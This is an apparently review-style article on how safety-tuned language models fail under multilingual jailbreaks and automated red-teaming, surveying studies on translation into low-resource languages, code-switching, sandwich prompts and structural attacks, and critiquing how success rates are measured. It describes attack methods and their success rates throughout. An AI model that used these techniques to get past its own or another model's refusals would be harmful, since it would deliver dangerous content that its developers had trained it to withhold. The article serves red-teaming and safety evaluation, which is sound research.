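# Multilingual weaknesses of safety-tuned language models under automated red-teaming

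## Safety tuning, jailbreaks and automated red-teaming

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to its probability given the preceding text. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of documents in many languages. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model most of its abilities, including some that could help a person do harm. Developers therefore add safety tuning, which is further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-tuned model to give a harmful answer it was trained to withhold. Red-teaming is the deliberate search for such inputs so that developers can repair the model. In automated red-teaming, software chooses or writes the inputs, sends them to the model and scores the answers.

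Language comes into it because most public safety data is in English, while people use the models in dozens of other languages.

### How a model learns to refuse

Safety tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write suitable answers to harmful requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes mixing this safety data with ordinary helpful answers and with "borderline" examples, which help the model tell safe requests from unsafe ones that resemble them. These examples matter because safety tuning can also teach a model to refuse safe requests, which makes it less useful. Meta therefore tracked false refusals as well as harmful answers.

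A later stage of training often uses pairs of answers. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduces a dataset for one such method, direct preference optimisation. Each entry holds a harmful request, a "chosen" answer that refuses it and a "rejected" answer that complies. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The dataset has more than 4,000 entries in each of 12 European languages, across 14 categories of crime.

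Safety tuning shifts the model's probabilities so that a refusal becomes the likely continuation of a request resembling those in the tuning data. It does not give the model a list of forbidden topics. Researchers therefore have to measure how well this carries over to requests that look different, for instance because they are in Latvian.

There is little public data for safety tuning or testing in languages other than English. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 113 (78.5%) were in English only. Just six of the 144 consisted of good example conversations made specifically for training, and most of the rest were tests. Safety research also concentrates on English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences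 and found that English was studied almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. About half of the English-only papers did not say which language they studied. Yong and colleagues also examined 24 top-ranked models with published technical reports. Twenty of the models had wide multilingual support, and five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming in several languages.

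These counts cover only public data. Meta writes that safety knowledge in English "does not readily transfer" to other languages and that it collected safety data for each supported language. Developers' private data may therefore be less uneven across languages than the open datasets, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

In *How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026), Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag describe safety datasets as still heavily English-centred and give practical reasons why the gap is slow to close. Native speakers willing to do the unpleasant work of producing safety data are expensive and slow to recruit, and human red-teamers rarely cover small languages at scale. Machine translation is cheap but carries English content over unchanged, so it misses the local groups, events and slurs that make a request harmful in a particular place. Another language model asked to write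 the data refuses because it has been safety-tuned too.

### The hypothesis of mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the standard account of why such an imbalance might matter. Pre-training uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety tuning, so a model gains abilities that safety tuning did not cover. When a request calls on those abilities, the model can follow it but has not learned to refuse it. Wei and colleagues named this mismatched generalisation. Developers claimed at the time that safety training generalised across languages, and Wei and colleagues advised caution about how far it did.

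Applied to languages, the hypothesis requires that the model saw enough of a language in pre-training to follow the request and write a usable answer, and that safety tuning gave it too little training in refusing in that language. The danger should therefore not simply grow as a language gets rarer. With very little pre-training in a language, the model may fail to refuse but still produce nothing of value. Meta's red team reported that attacks in lower-resource languages (those with little text available for training) often got poor-quality output. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists both uneven pre-training and a shortage of native-language preference data among the causes of the safety gap. Under the hypothesis, these two causes partly offset each other, because limited pre-training also limits what the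 model can do for an attacker.

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran something close to a direct test. They took versions of two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other developers had already removed, retrained them on different mixtures of languages, and measured the failure rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. They counted six languages as low-resource: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the average failure rate in those six was 68.69% before retraining. Retraining on English-only data reduced it to 9.06%, and retraining on data in all 12 languages reduced it to 0.77%. The gap between the two was widest in Slovenian, where the failure rate was 19.80% with English-only data and 1.47% with all 12 languages.

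On the larger model, then, refusals learned in English transfer substantially to other languages, but not completely. The order flipped on the 8-billion-parameter model, where English-only data left 3.29% in the same six languages and the 12-language data left 5.98%. The 12-language set was also 12 times as large (34,668 examples against 2,889), so some of its advantage on the larger model could come from quantity. In addition, a model with its refusals removed is not quite equivalent to one that never had any, because traces of Meta's original multilingual tuning may have survived.

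Recent tests of ordinary models have produced equally mixed results. Neuwinger and colleagues gave eight open models 200 harmful requests in English and in translation. Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, gave harmful answers to none of the requests in English and to an average of 13.7% in translation, much as the mismatched generalisation hypothesis would predict. Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern, with 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation. Mismatched generalisation does not by itself explain why a model would be weakest in English, the language with the most safety data. It is best treated as a hypothesis that fits some models. Researchers have been studying where it fits since 2023, beginning with translation tests such as *All Languages Matter*.

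### The red-teaming loop

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, set out the basic automated procedure. One language model writes test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. Half a million generated questions drew 18,444 offensive replies (3.7%) from a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. They then fed the questions that had drawn offensive replies back into the question-writing model to produce more like them.

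A multilingual version also chooses which languages to use. Suppose the software draws a harmful request, R, from a pool of 100. It can write R in one language, mix languages within a message (code-switching), or spread R over a conversation whose turns differ in language. If it picks Swahili alone, it translates R and sends it to the target model, which in this example refuses. A judge, the model or person that decides whether an answer is harmful, reads the request and the answer and returns a 0. The software records "R, Swahili, 0" and picks again. This time it sends R partly in Swahili and then partly in Italian. The target complies, the judge returns a 1, and the software records the second result. The loop runs until the software has used up its query budget, the number of inputs it may send to the target.

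Search methods differ in how they choose the next test. Random selection draws from the remaining candidates without using past results. Guided methods use those results. For example, a bandit algorithm favours options that have worked well so far while still trying others, and Bayesian optimisation fits a predictive model to past results and uses it to choose the next test.

Automated red-teaming uses guidance because there are so many candidates. With ten languages, R has 10 single-language versions, 90 versions that use two different languages in a particular order, and 720 that use three. The pool of 100 requests therefore has 1,000, 9,000 and 72,000 candidates respectively, before counting variation in where the language changes. If order made no difference, the 90 would fall to 45 and the 720 to 120.

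A guided loop can also reach a high success rate by exploiting one weakness repeatedly, which reveals little about others. When Perez and colleagues trained their question-writing model to maximise offensive replies, its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the word "invisible". A multilingual search could similarly achieve a high success rate by relying on a single language pair to which the target model is vulnerable.

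Newer systems have the judge report more. In *CART* (2026), the judge scores each answer from 0 to 100, and its assessment feeds the next step in a closed loop. For tests of cross-lingual robustness, the judge is instructed to count it as a failure if the target applies materially weaker safeguards in one language than in another. Every later step depends on the judge being right, and judges make mistakes, possibly more in some languages than in others.

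### Two meanings of attack success rate

The usual summary of such a test is the attack success rate. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark for automated red-teaming, defines it for a given harmful behaviour y as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where x₁ to x_N are the test inputs, f(xᵢ) is the target's answer to input i, and c is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in that answer and 0 if not. This is a rate per attempt. Many studies report a rate per request instead: they try each request several times and count it as broken if at least one attempt works.

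Suppose a test tries 10 requests in 5 languages each, and 5 of the 50 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 10%. The success rate per request is 50% if the 5 successes fall on different requests, but only 10% if they all fall on the same one.

Extra attempts push the rate per request up even when nothing about the attack improves. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K:

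| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 67.2% | 89.3% | over 99.9% |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a published study that declared one jailbreak method more effective than another after allowing the first 392 answers per request and the second only one. With 392 attempts, a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once 98% of the time. As a baseline, Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 50 times each, with the randomness of the answers increased. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on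 the same model, though that comparison used a different judge.

An average success rate doesn't show how success is distributed across requests. A 20% rate per attempt could mean that every request has a 20% chance of succeeding each time, in which case about two thirds of requests will succeed at least once in five attempts. It could also mean that a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case more attempts won't raise the total above a fifth. Telling these cases apart requires repeating each attack. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running every distinct attack many times, each time without earlier conversation, and recording the share of runs that succeed.

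If a study tries a request in ten languages and counts the attack as successful when any of them works, the fair comparison is ten attempts in English. Compared with a single English attempt, the ten languages would look more dangerous even if language had no effect, because they give the attack ten chances to succeed instead of one.

### Language, order and search

Claims about multilingual jailbreaks often combine several questions that need different experiments. Testing whether language changes the chance of failure requires sending the same content in different languages, with the same number of attempts and an equally reliable judge in each.

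Testing whether language order affects a jailbreak's chance of success requires keeping the content and the set of languages the same and varying only the sequence. If a prompt that mixes Swahili and Italian succeeds more often than an English one, that isn't evidence about order, because the languages and the mixing changed too. The Swahili-first prompt would have to succeed more often than the same prompt with Italian first.

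Whether a search method finds failures in fewer queries is a question about the tester. A fair comparison gives each method the same candidates, target model, judge and query budget. Each turn must count as a query, so a three-turn conversation uses three queries even though it may produce only one verdict. The answer does not settle the other two questions. Guided search could beat random selection by learning which requests most easily cause failures, without language playing any part. Order could also matter a great deal even if guidance saves few queries. For example, if half of all candidates succeed, random selection finds a failure in about two tries.

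## Tests that translate the same requests into many languages

To test whether language affects a model's refusals, researchers usually translate a list of harmful English requests into each test language, send every version to the same models under the same settings, and have a judge label the answers. This gives an attack success rate for each combination of model and language. Because the requests are the same in every language, a higher rate in Bengali than in German can't be due to easier topics in the Bengali set.

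Most of these studies send each request once per language at a "temperature" of 0, which means the model always picks the most probable next piece of text. The success rate per attempt is then the same as the success rate per request, unless a study pools several languages and counts a request as successful if it works in any of them, as both of the best-known early studies did.

### What else changes with the language

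Translating a request changes its wording and sometimes its meaning. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, had a language model check 3,355 prompts, most of them partly or wholly machine-translated into Chinese or Spanish. It rejected 270 for losing the intent of the original, but 24 of those were unaltered English copyright requests, so the check was unreliable.

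Zhou and colleagues distinguish the part of a request that tells the assistant what to produce, such as a script or a set of steps, from the part that names the harmful activity. Translating the whole request changes the language of both parts, so if refusals then drop, the test can't show which translated part caused the drop.

Answers are harder to judge outside English because a model may neither refuse nor comply, but instead repeat itself, wander off the subject or translate the request back into English. *Minionese* (2026) translates answers into English and counts an attack as successful unless its classifier labels the answer a refusal. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, puts these answers in a separate category called deflection. In its tests, switching from English to African languages did not consistently raise the rate of harmful answers, but models refused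 less often and deflected much more often. Many of those deflections would count as safety failures under the *Minionese* rule, while a study that reported only harmful answers could miss the change entirely.

Because translated lists miss local harms, some studies also adapt the requests. In *TukaBench*, requests adapted to local culture exposed more failures than direct translations. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced generic terms in translated requests with local groups, events and institutions, but only where a local name fitted the request. On seven of their eight models, however, the localised HarmBench requests drew harmful answers less often on average than the plain translations, although some attacks worked only in localised form.

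### GPT-4 in twelve languages

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard English list, into 12 languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and translated the answers back into English. Human annotators then labelled each answer as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear.

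The abstract reports that GPT-4 engaged with the requests in low-resource languages 79% of the time. This figure counts a request as broken if any of four low-resource languages got a harmful answer. No single language came close to it:

| Language of the request | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% |
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
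| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |
| Any of these four low-resource languages | 79.04% | | |
| Any of Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai, Hebrew | 21.92% | | |
| Any of Chinese, Arabic, Italian, Hindi | 10.96% | | |

The average across the four low-resource languages is 35%. The pooled figure of 79% is the right one for the attacker Yong and colleagues had in mind, who tries several languages and keeps whichever answer is useful. Comparing the three language groups is fair because each pools four languages, and the gap from 79% to 11% is large. Comparing 79% with the English figure of 0.96% is unfair because the attacker gets four tries in one case and only one in the other.

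Pooling results across languages also affects the claim that translation matches or beats specialised jailbreaks. A popular role-play jailbreak in English succeeded on 55.77% of the requests with one try each, slightly more than Zulu alone. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues repeats the pooled 79% as the success rate of translating into low-resource languages, without the rule used to count successes, and contrasts it with rates below 15% for high-resource languages, which are single-language figures.

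The ranking of languages depends on how the unclear answers are scored. Zulu is the most dangerous of the four if only harmful answers count. If every answer other than a refusal counts, as in *Minionese*, Hmong is the most dangerous, at 95%. Many of the unclear answers would have been useless to an attacker. GPT-4 identified the language and translated the request, explained what a computer virus is instead of how to release one, or took "script" to mean a play. Yong and colleagues did not determine whether bad translation or GPT-4's weak command of these languages caused the unclear answers. They found that the harmful answers were less detailed than those produced by the English role-play jailbreak.

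### MultiJail and its two settings

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues addressed the translation problem by hiring native speakers. The researchers classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text: above 1% for high-resource, between 0.1% and 1% for medium-resource, and below 0.1% for low-resource. In a small first trial of 15 requests in 30 languages, ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. The researchers then built MultiJail, a set of 315 English requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. Other native speakers checked a sample of the translations.

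They tested the June 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in two settings. The "unintentional" setting sends the translated request on its own, as a user with no plan to break the model might. The "intentional" setting places a well-known English jailbreak in front of the translated request. GPT-4 judged the answers after translation into English, having agreed well with human labels in the earlier trial. The rates of unsafe answers were:

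| Language of the request | ChatGPT, unintentional | GPT-4, unintentional | ChatGPT, intentional | GPT-4, intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% | 72.06% | 28.25% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.34% | 3.60% | 81.90% | 40.21% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.32% | 4.13% | 81.48% | 37.14% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.92% | 10.16% | 79.37% | 44.76% |
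| Average of the nine | 10.19% | 5.96% | 80.92% | 40.71% |
| Any of the nine | 44.76% | 27.30% | 99.37% | 79.05% |

In the unintentional setting, requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to get an unsafe answer, but rates varied widely between individual languages. Among the low-resource languages, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28.25% of requests in Bengali but only 7.94% in Swahili, the same rate as in Vietnamese, a high-resource language. The rate in Thai, a medium-resource language, was 18.10%. Without Bengali, ChatGPT's average for low-resource languages would have been lower than its average for medium-resource ones.

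When Deng and colleagues replaced human translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average rose only slightly, from 10.19% to 11.15%. That result may not hold for smaller languages. In the multi-turn tests in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), using human translators raised success rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu by about 30%, so machine translation had made the models look safer than they were.

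In the intentional setting, the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages almost disappeared. Deng and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak dominates the model's decision, so the language of the request makes little difference. When they translated the jailbreak as well as the request, ChatGPT's average rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the steepest fall in low-resource languages. They attribute this to the model not understanding the translated jailbreak well enough to follow it. Weakness in a language may therefore make a model less likely to refuse, but also make a complicated attack harder to carry out.

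### Whether language adds to another attack

The MultiJail figures can also be used to ask whether two weaknesses compound. If language and a jailbreak simply add up, changing the language should raise the success rate by the same number of points with the jailbreak as without it. Writing r for the success rate, the departure from that is

interaction = (r[jailbreak, other language] − r[jailbreak, English]) − (r[plain, other language] − r[plain, English])

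An interaction of zero means that the effects of the language and the jailbreak add. A positive interaction means that they reinforce each other, and a negative one means that the jailbreak shrinks or reverses the effect of language. Averaged over the nine languages, the interaction in 2023 was −0.7 points on ChatGPT, where the effects roughly added, and +7.5 points on GPT-4, where they reinforced each other.

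The measure has a ceiling. If a jailbreak succeeds 95% of the time in English, another language can add at most 5 percentage points, however weak the model is in that language. Large negative values are therefore most informative when the success rate falls below the English rate.

### Ten languages, six models and two attacks

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) reports a much larger version of this comparison. It used 200 requests from HarmBench and the 520 from AdvBench in ten languages: four high-resource (English, Spanish, German and Chinese), three medium-resource (Arabic, Turkish and Korean) and three low-resource (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu). The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two of Meta's Llama 3.1.

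Each model received every request in three forms: the plain request, a "logic" attack, and an adversarial prompt. The logic attack rewrites the request as an expression in formal logic, with the names in it translated. The adversarial prompt adds rules against refusing and a piece of text tuned to make the model agree. For all six models, Atil and colleagues used a version tuned on GPT-4o.

GPT-4o judged the answers in their original languages because this was more accurate in preliminary tests than translating them first, as *Minionese* did. As a check, native speakers labelled 100 answers in each language except Swahili, for which there was no annotator. Agreement scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

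The abstract says that high-resource languages are safer under plain requests but more vulnerable under adversarial ones. The table below averages the HarmBench rates of unsafe answers over the four high-resource and the three low-resource languages:

| Model | Plain: high / low | Logic attack: high / low | Adversarial prompt: high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% / 5.8% | 56.1% / 59.8% | 21.4% / 52.7% |
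| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.1% / 3.3% | 8.4% / 14.7% | 22.5% / 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% / 40.2% | 60.1% / 43.2% | 42.9% / 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% / 49.7% | 64.5% / 37.5% | 92.9% / 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.8% / 30.2% | 53.5% / 38.5% | 97.3% / 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.1% / 36.3% | 69.5% / 27.2% | 94.9% / 72.0% |

The reversal occurs on the Qwen models and the smaller Llama, where low-resource languages go from clearly weaker to clearly stronger under either attack. The larger Llama reverses only under the logic attack. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 show no reversal in these averages, and under the adversarial prompt GPT-4o is more than twice as vulnerable in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The AdvBench results are broadly similar, though the logic-attack gap nearly closes on the larger Qwen model and tips slightly towards high-resource languages on GPT-4o.

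Models can differ widely in how an attack affects Bengali compared with English. The adversarial prompt raised GPT-4o's unsafe rate from 4% to 15% in English and from 8% to 82% in Bengali, an interaction (the Bengali increase minus the English increase) of +63 points. On the smaller Llama, the same prompt raised the rate from 6% to 94.5% in English and from 54% to 72.5% in Bengali, an interaction of −70 points. The −70 is partly a ceiling effect, since the Bengali rate could rise by at most 46 points, but the attacked model was still less vulnerable in Bengali than in English.

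Atil and colleagues offer an explanation close to the one Deng and colleagues gave for translated jailbreaks: models are more proficient in high-resource languages, so they are better at understanding oddly phrased requests, but safety tuning has not prepared them to refuse requests in that form. If so, the reversal should be strongest in models that understand low-resource languages poorly. The general-knowledge scores that Atil and colleagues report fit this, though six models are too few to settle the matter. In Swahili, Sonnet 4 answered 75% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 73%, and neither shows the reversal. The larger Llama scored 59% and reverses under one attack. The other three models scored between 35% and 40% and reverse under both attacks.

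The study's judge could label an answer safe, unsafe or invalid, but the published rates cover only the unsafe answers, which weakens the case for calling low-resource languages "safer" under attack. On the smaller Llama under the adversarial prompt, the unsafe rate was 94.5% in English and 60% in Telugu. The lower rate could come from more refusals or more gibberish, and the unsafe rate alone can't show which, as Atil and colleagues acknowledge.

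Wording is the other problem with comparing languages. Replacing the names inside the logical expressions with synonyms changed the unsafe rate on HarmBench by 31 points for the smaller Qwen in English and by 30 points for GPT-4o in Telugu. Translation also involves choosing among synonyms, so differences of 10 or 20 points between languages under the logic attack may be due as much to the translator's word choices as to the language.

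A model can respond very differently in English and in other high-resource languages. Under the adversarial prompt, Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to none of the HarmBench requests in English, but to 30.5% in German, 44% in Turkish and 45% in Chinese. The Chinese rate was nearly as high as the rate in Swahili (47.5%). In one Turkish example, the model gave instructions for disabling the tracker on a rental scooter. In English, it remarked on the attempted attack and declined. Atil and colleagues think this apparent recognition of adversarial prompts may explain the model's robustness in English. Judging by these rates, it did not carry over well to the other languages.

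### An attack that lost force in other languages

*Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (Addagada, 2026) tested the compounding idea directly, using an attack that disguises a harmful request as a data-completion exercise. The model continues a pattern and never treats the request as something to accept or refuse. The security firm Adversa AI introduced the attack earlier in 2026 on OpenAI models, where it succeeded at most 24% of the time on GPT-5.4. Addagada tried it on two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite, with 30 HarmBench requests and 30 about financial crime, such as money laundering and evading identity checks.

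The attack prompt stayed in English throughout. In the multilingual versions, an added instruction told the model to write its answer in Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. A Gemini model judged the answers and counted a success only if an answer was on topic and specific enough to act on. The success rates were:

| Model and requests | Plain, English | Attack, English | Attack, Spanish | Attack, Hindi | Attack, Arabic |
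|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite, HarmBench | 3.4% | 80.0% | 72.4% | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| Flash, HarmBench | 0.0% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Flash-Lite, financial crime | 6.7% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 69.0% | 100.0% |
| Flash, financial crime | 0.0% | 100.0% | 62.1% | 60.0% | 33.3% |

The attack transferred to Google's models and worked far better on them than the figures for OpenAI's models would suggest, though Addagada calls the comparison only indicative because the judges and requests differed. Asking for another language did not strengthen the attack. The success rate was lower than in English in 11 of the 12 non-English conditions and higher by a single request in the other. A repeat with a DeepSeek model as a second judge gave the same pattern, and the two judges agreed on 93% of the answers.

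Addagada gives two reasons for the decline. The first is that the attack had already got past refusal, so switching to a language in which the model refuses less could not help further, while the model's weaker writing in that language still made its answers vaguer. Earlier work on multilingual safety calls this the "relevance curse", and it corresponds to the unclear answers in the GPT-4 study. The second reason applies to the largest drop, from 100% to 33.3% on the financial requests in Arabic. On the financial requests, Flash ignored the instruction to answer in Spanish or Arabic in most cases and replied in English, and the instruction seems to have acted as an extra prompt to refuse. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how the model writes Arabic.

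The study is good evidence that asking for the answer in another language can blunt an attack, at least on these two models, but this is a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. The requests were always in English, so the models never had to recognise harm in another language, which is where mismatched generalisation would predict a weakness. Addagada also did not send plain requests in the other languages, so the interaction defined above can't be calculated. The English success rates were already 80% to 100%, which left little room for an increase. Addagada reports a probability of about 0.003 that chance alone would produce such a lopsided result. That calculation treats the 12 comparisons as independent, although each English baseline is used in three of them and the requests repeat. Addagada, an independent researcher, presents the work as a pilot with 30 requests per condition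 and one run.

In the MultiJail tests, translating the request while leaving the jailbreak in English raised the success rate. Translating the jailbreak as well lowered it, as did Addagada's change to the language of the answer. One reading is that another language helps an attacker when it obscures the harmful request, but hurts when it makes the jailbreak harder for the model to follow or the answer harder to write. This would explain both sets of results, but no single study has separately varied the languages of the request, the jailbreak and the answer.

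### Are low-resource languages always the weak point?

There is good evidence that safety-tuned models refuse plain harmful requests less often in low-resource languages, though the pattern does not always hold. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones, across three models and 23 languages. The Qwen and Llama rows in the table from Atil and colleagues are consistent with this.

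The leading commercial models had largely closed this gap for plain requests by 2025. In 2023, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 13.27% of the AdvBench requests in Bengali. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 0.77% of the Bengali requests and to none in Swahili or Telugu. The drop is large, although the tests used different judges and some answers not counted as unsafe may have been invalid rather than safe. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* also concludes that simply translating requests into such languages no longer works well as an attack, although conversations over several turns still do.

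Some models give harmful answers more often in English than in translation. Neuwinger and colleagues found this for Llama 3.3 with both of their request sets. For Google's Gemma 4, the result depended on the requests. Harmful answers fell from 6.5% in English to 4.2% in translation on HarmBench, but rose from 0.8% to 3.2% on 500 requests from WildGuardMix. Testing Gemma with only one of these sets would have led to a conclusion about language that the other set contradicts.

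Neither low-resource nor high-resource languages are consistently more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Lemofouet and colleagues cite Atil and colleagues for the finding that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable to both kinds of jailbreak, but Atil and colleagues report the opposite in their abstract. The pattern reported in the abstract doesn't hold for GPT-4o or Sonnet 4 on HarmBench.

Studies also label the same languages differently. Yong and colleagues counted Hindi and Arabic as high-resource in 2023, Deng and colleagues put both in the medium group, and Addagada used them as the lower-resource end of the scale. Bengali is mid-resource in the GPT-4 study and low-resource in MultiJail. A model's ability in a language may be a better guide to its safety in that language than the amount of text on the web. Atil and colleagues found that models tended to give fewer unsafe answers to plain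 HarmBench requests in languages where their general accuracy was higher (rank correlation −0.70).

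## Experiments on the order and mixing of languages

Most translation tests put the whole request into one language. When a prompt or conversation contains several languages, the tester also has to choose their order, which can mean at least four things: where a harmful request sits among questions in other languages, how languages alternate within a sentence, the sequence of examples in a very long prompt, or the sequence of turns in a conversation. Researchers have studied all four, mostly separately, and an effect from one type of ordering doesn't imply an effect from another.

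### A request among questions in other languages

In *Sandwich Attack*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2024) placed one harmful request among harmless questions in several other languages and reported an overall success rate above 50% on five chatbots. They did not vary the request's position systematically. In preliminary trials, the request drew more harmful answers from the middle of the list than from the end, partly because models often answered the early questions at length and ran out of room before reaching the last one. The paper gives no rates for these trials.

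Their evidence on which language should come first is just as weak. They noticed that opening with a Japanese question seemed to trigger refusals from Llama 2, but again gave no counts. They also changed the languages, instructions and questions for each model until the attack worked, so it's hard to attribute any particular success to the arrangement of languages.

Models also often refused when English text appeared in the prompt. If that holds generally, whether a prompt contains English may matter more than where the English appears.

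### Mixing languages within a sentence

Yoo, Yang and Lee ran the main test of code-switching in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (2024), or CSRT. For each of the 315 MultiJail requests, they gave GPT-4o the English version and its nine translations and had it combine them into one request. The combined requests contained about eight languages on average. English made up roughly a fifth of the text, and the other nine languages had nearly equal shares.

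They tested ten models in May and June 2024 and published detailed results for six: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, and small versions of Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Mistral. For comparison, they also ran the single-language requests and their own version of the Sandwich prompt, which mixes languages between sentences. GPT-4o scored every answer on whether it was harmful, whether it contained a refusal phrase, and whether it showed that the model had understood the request. An answer could count as both harmful and a refusal, for instance if it began with an apology and then complied. Averaged over the six models, the scores were:

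| Form of the request | Harmful answer | Refusal phrase | Request understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2% | 97.5% | 92.8% |
| Chinese | 17.0% | 89.3% | 92.6% |
| Korean | 21.6% | 81.6% | 87.0% |
| Javanese | 26.0% | 61.7% | 63.2% |
| Mixed between sentences | 28.0% | 58.6% | 70.2% |
| Mixed within the sentence | 30.4% | 54.2% | 74.4% |

The abstract describes this as 46.7% more successful attacks than in English, which doesn't match these rates. The six-model average more than doubled, and the relative increase was above 90% for each model.

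English is a weak baseline for a claim about mixing, though. Javanese, a single low-resource language, reached 26.0% on its own, and mixing ten languages added only 4.4 points. The models also understood the mixed requests more often than the Javanese ones, presumably because the mixtures contained words from languages they knew well. If the models understood every request that they answered harmfully, then they gave harmful answers to 41% of the requests they understood, both for mixed requests and for Javanese ones. In that case, mixing produced more harmful answers than Javanese because the models understood more of the requests, not because they were more likely to comply with the ones they understood.

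The wording of the translations mattered about as much. When GPT-4o translated the English requests itself before mixing the languages, the average success rate fell from 30.4% to 26.2%, although the models understood these requests better. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the human translators had used slang and indirect phrasing, which the models were worse at recognising as harmful.

The comparison between the two kinds of mixing has a similar weakness. The between-sentence version contained four extra harmless questions, so it differed in length and content as well as in where the languages changed. Its average was 2.4 points lower, but on Claude 3 Sonnet the order was reversed, with 7.3% for mixing between sentences and 3.2% for mixing within them. That model gave harmful answers most often in plain Korean (13.4%). Most MultiJail requests come from a dataset that Anthropic published,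 and Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained Claude on them.

Yoo and colleagues then varied the languages in the mixture. They wrote a version of every request for each possible set of two, four, six, eight or ten of the ten languages, and tested GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the resulting 160,965 prompts. Attacks succeeded more often as the number of languages rose, and even two-language mixtures beat single-language requests. To study resource level, they fixed the number of languages at six and scored each set, counting 0 for English, 1 for a high-resource language, 2 for a medium-resource one and 3 for a low-resource one. Sets with higher scores drew more harmful answers.

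This is the most thorough evidence that the choice of languages in a mixture matters, but it doesn't show whether their order does. The sets were unordered, so Swahili with Italian was the same set as Italian with Swahili, and GPT-4o decided how to arrange the words. When a sentence changes language every word or two, the same language can also appear several times, so "first" and "last" describe little more than the opening and closing words.

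Mixing eight languages in a sentence is also far from how people write. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), a non-safety study of multilingual people talking to chatbots, only 1.6% to 3.2% of user messages mixed languages. Twelve of the 13 mixed messages paired English with one other language, and people mostly switched languages between messages. The two-language results from Yoo and colleagues are therefore closest to ordinary use. Mixing two languages can also affect guardrails, the separate classifiers that some developers use to screen a model's inputs and outputs. In *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (2024), adding words from one other language to English requests made the guardrails worse at detecting harmful ones.

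### The order of examples in a long prompt

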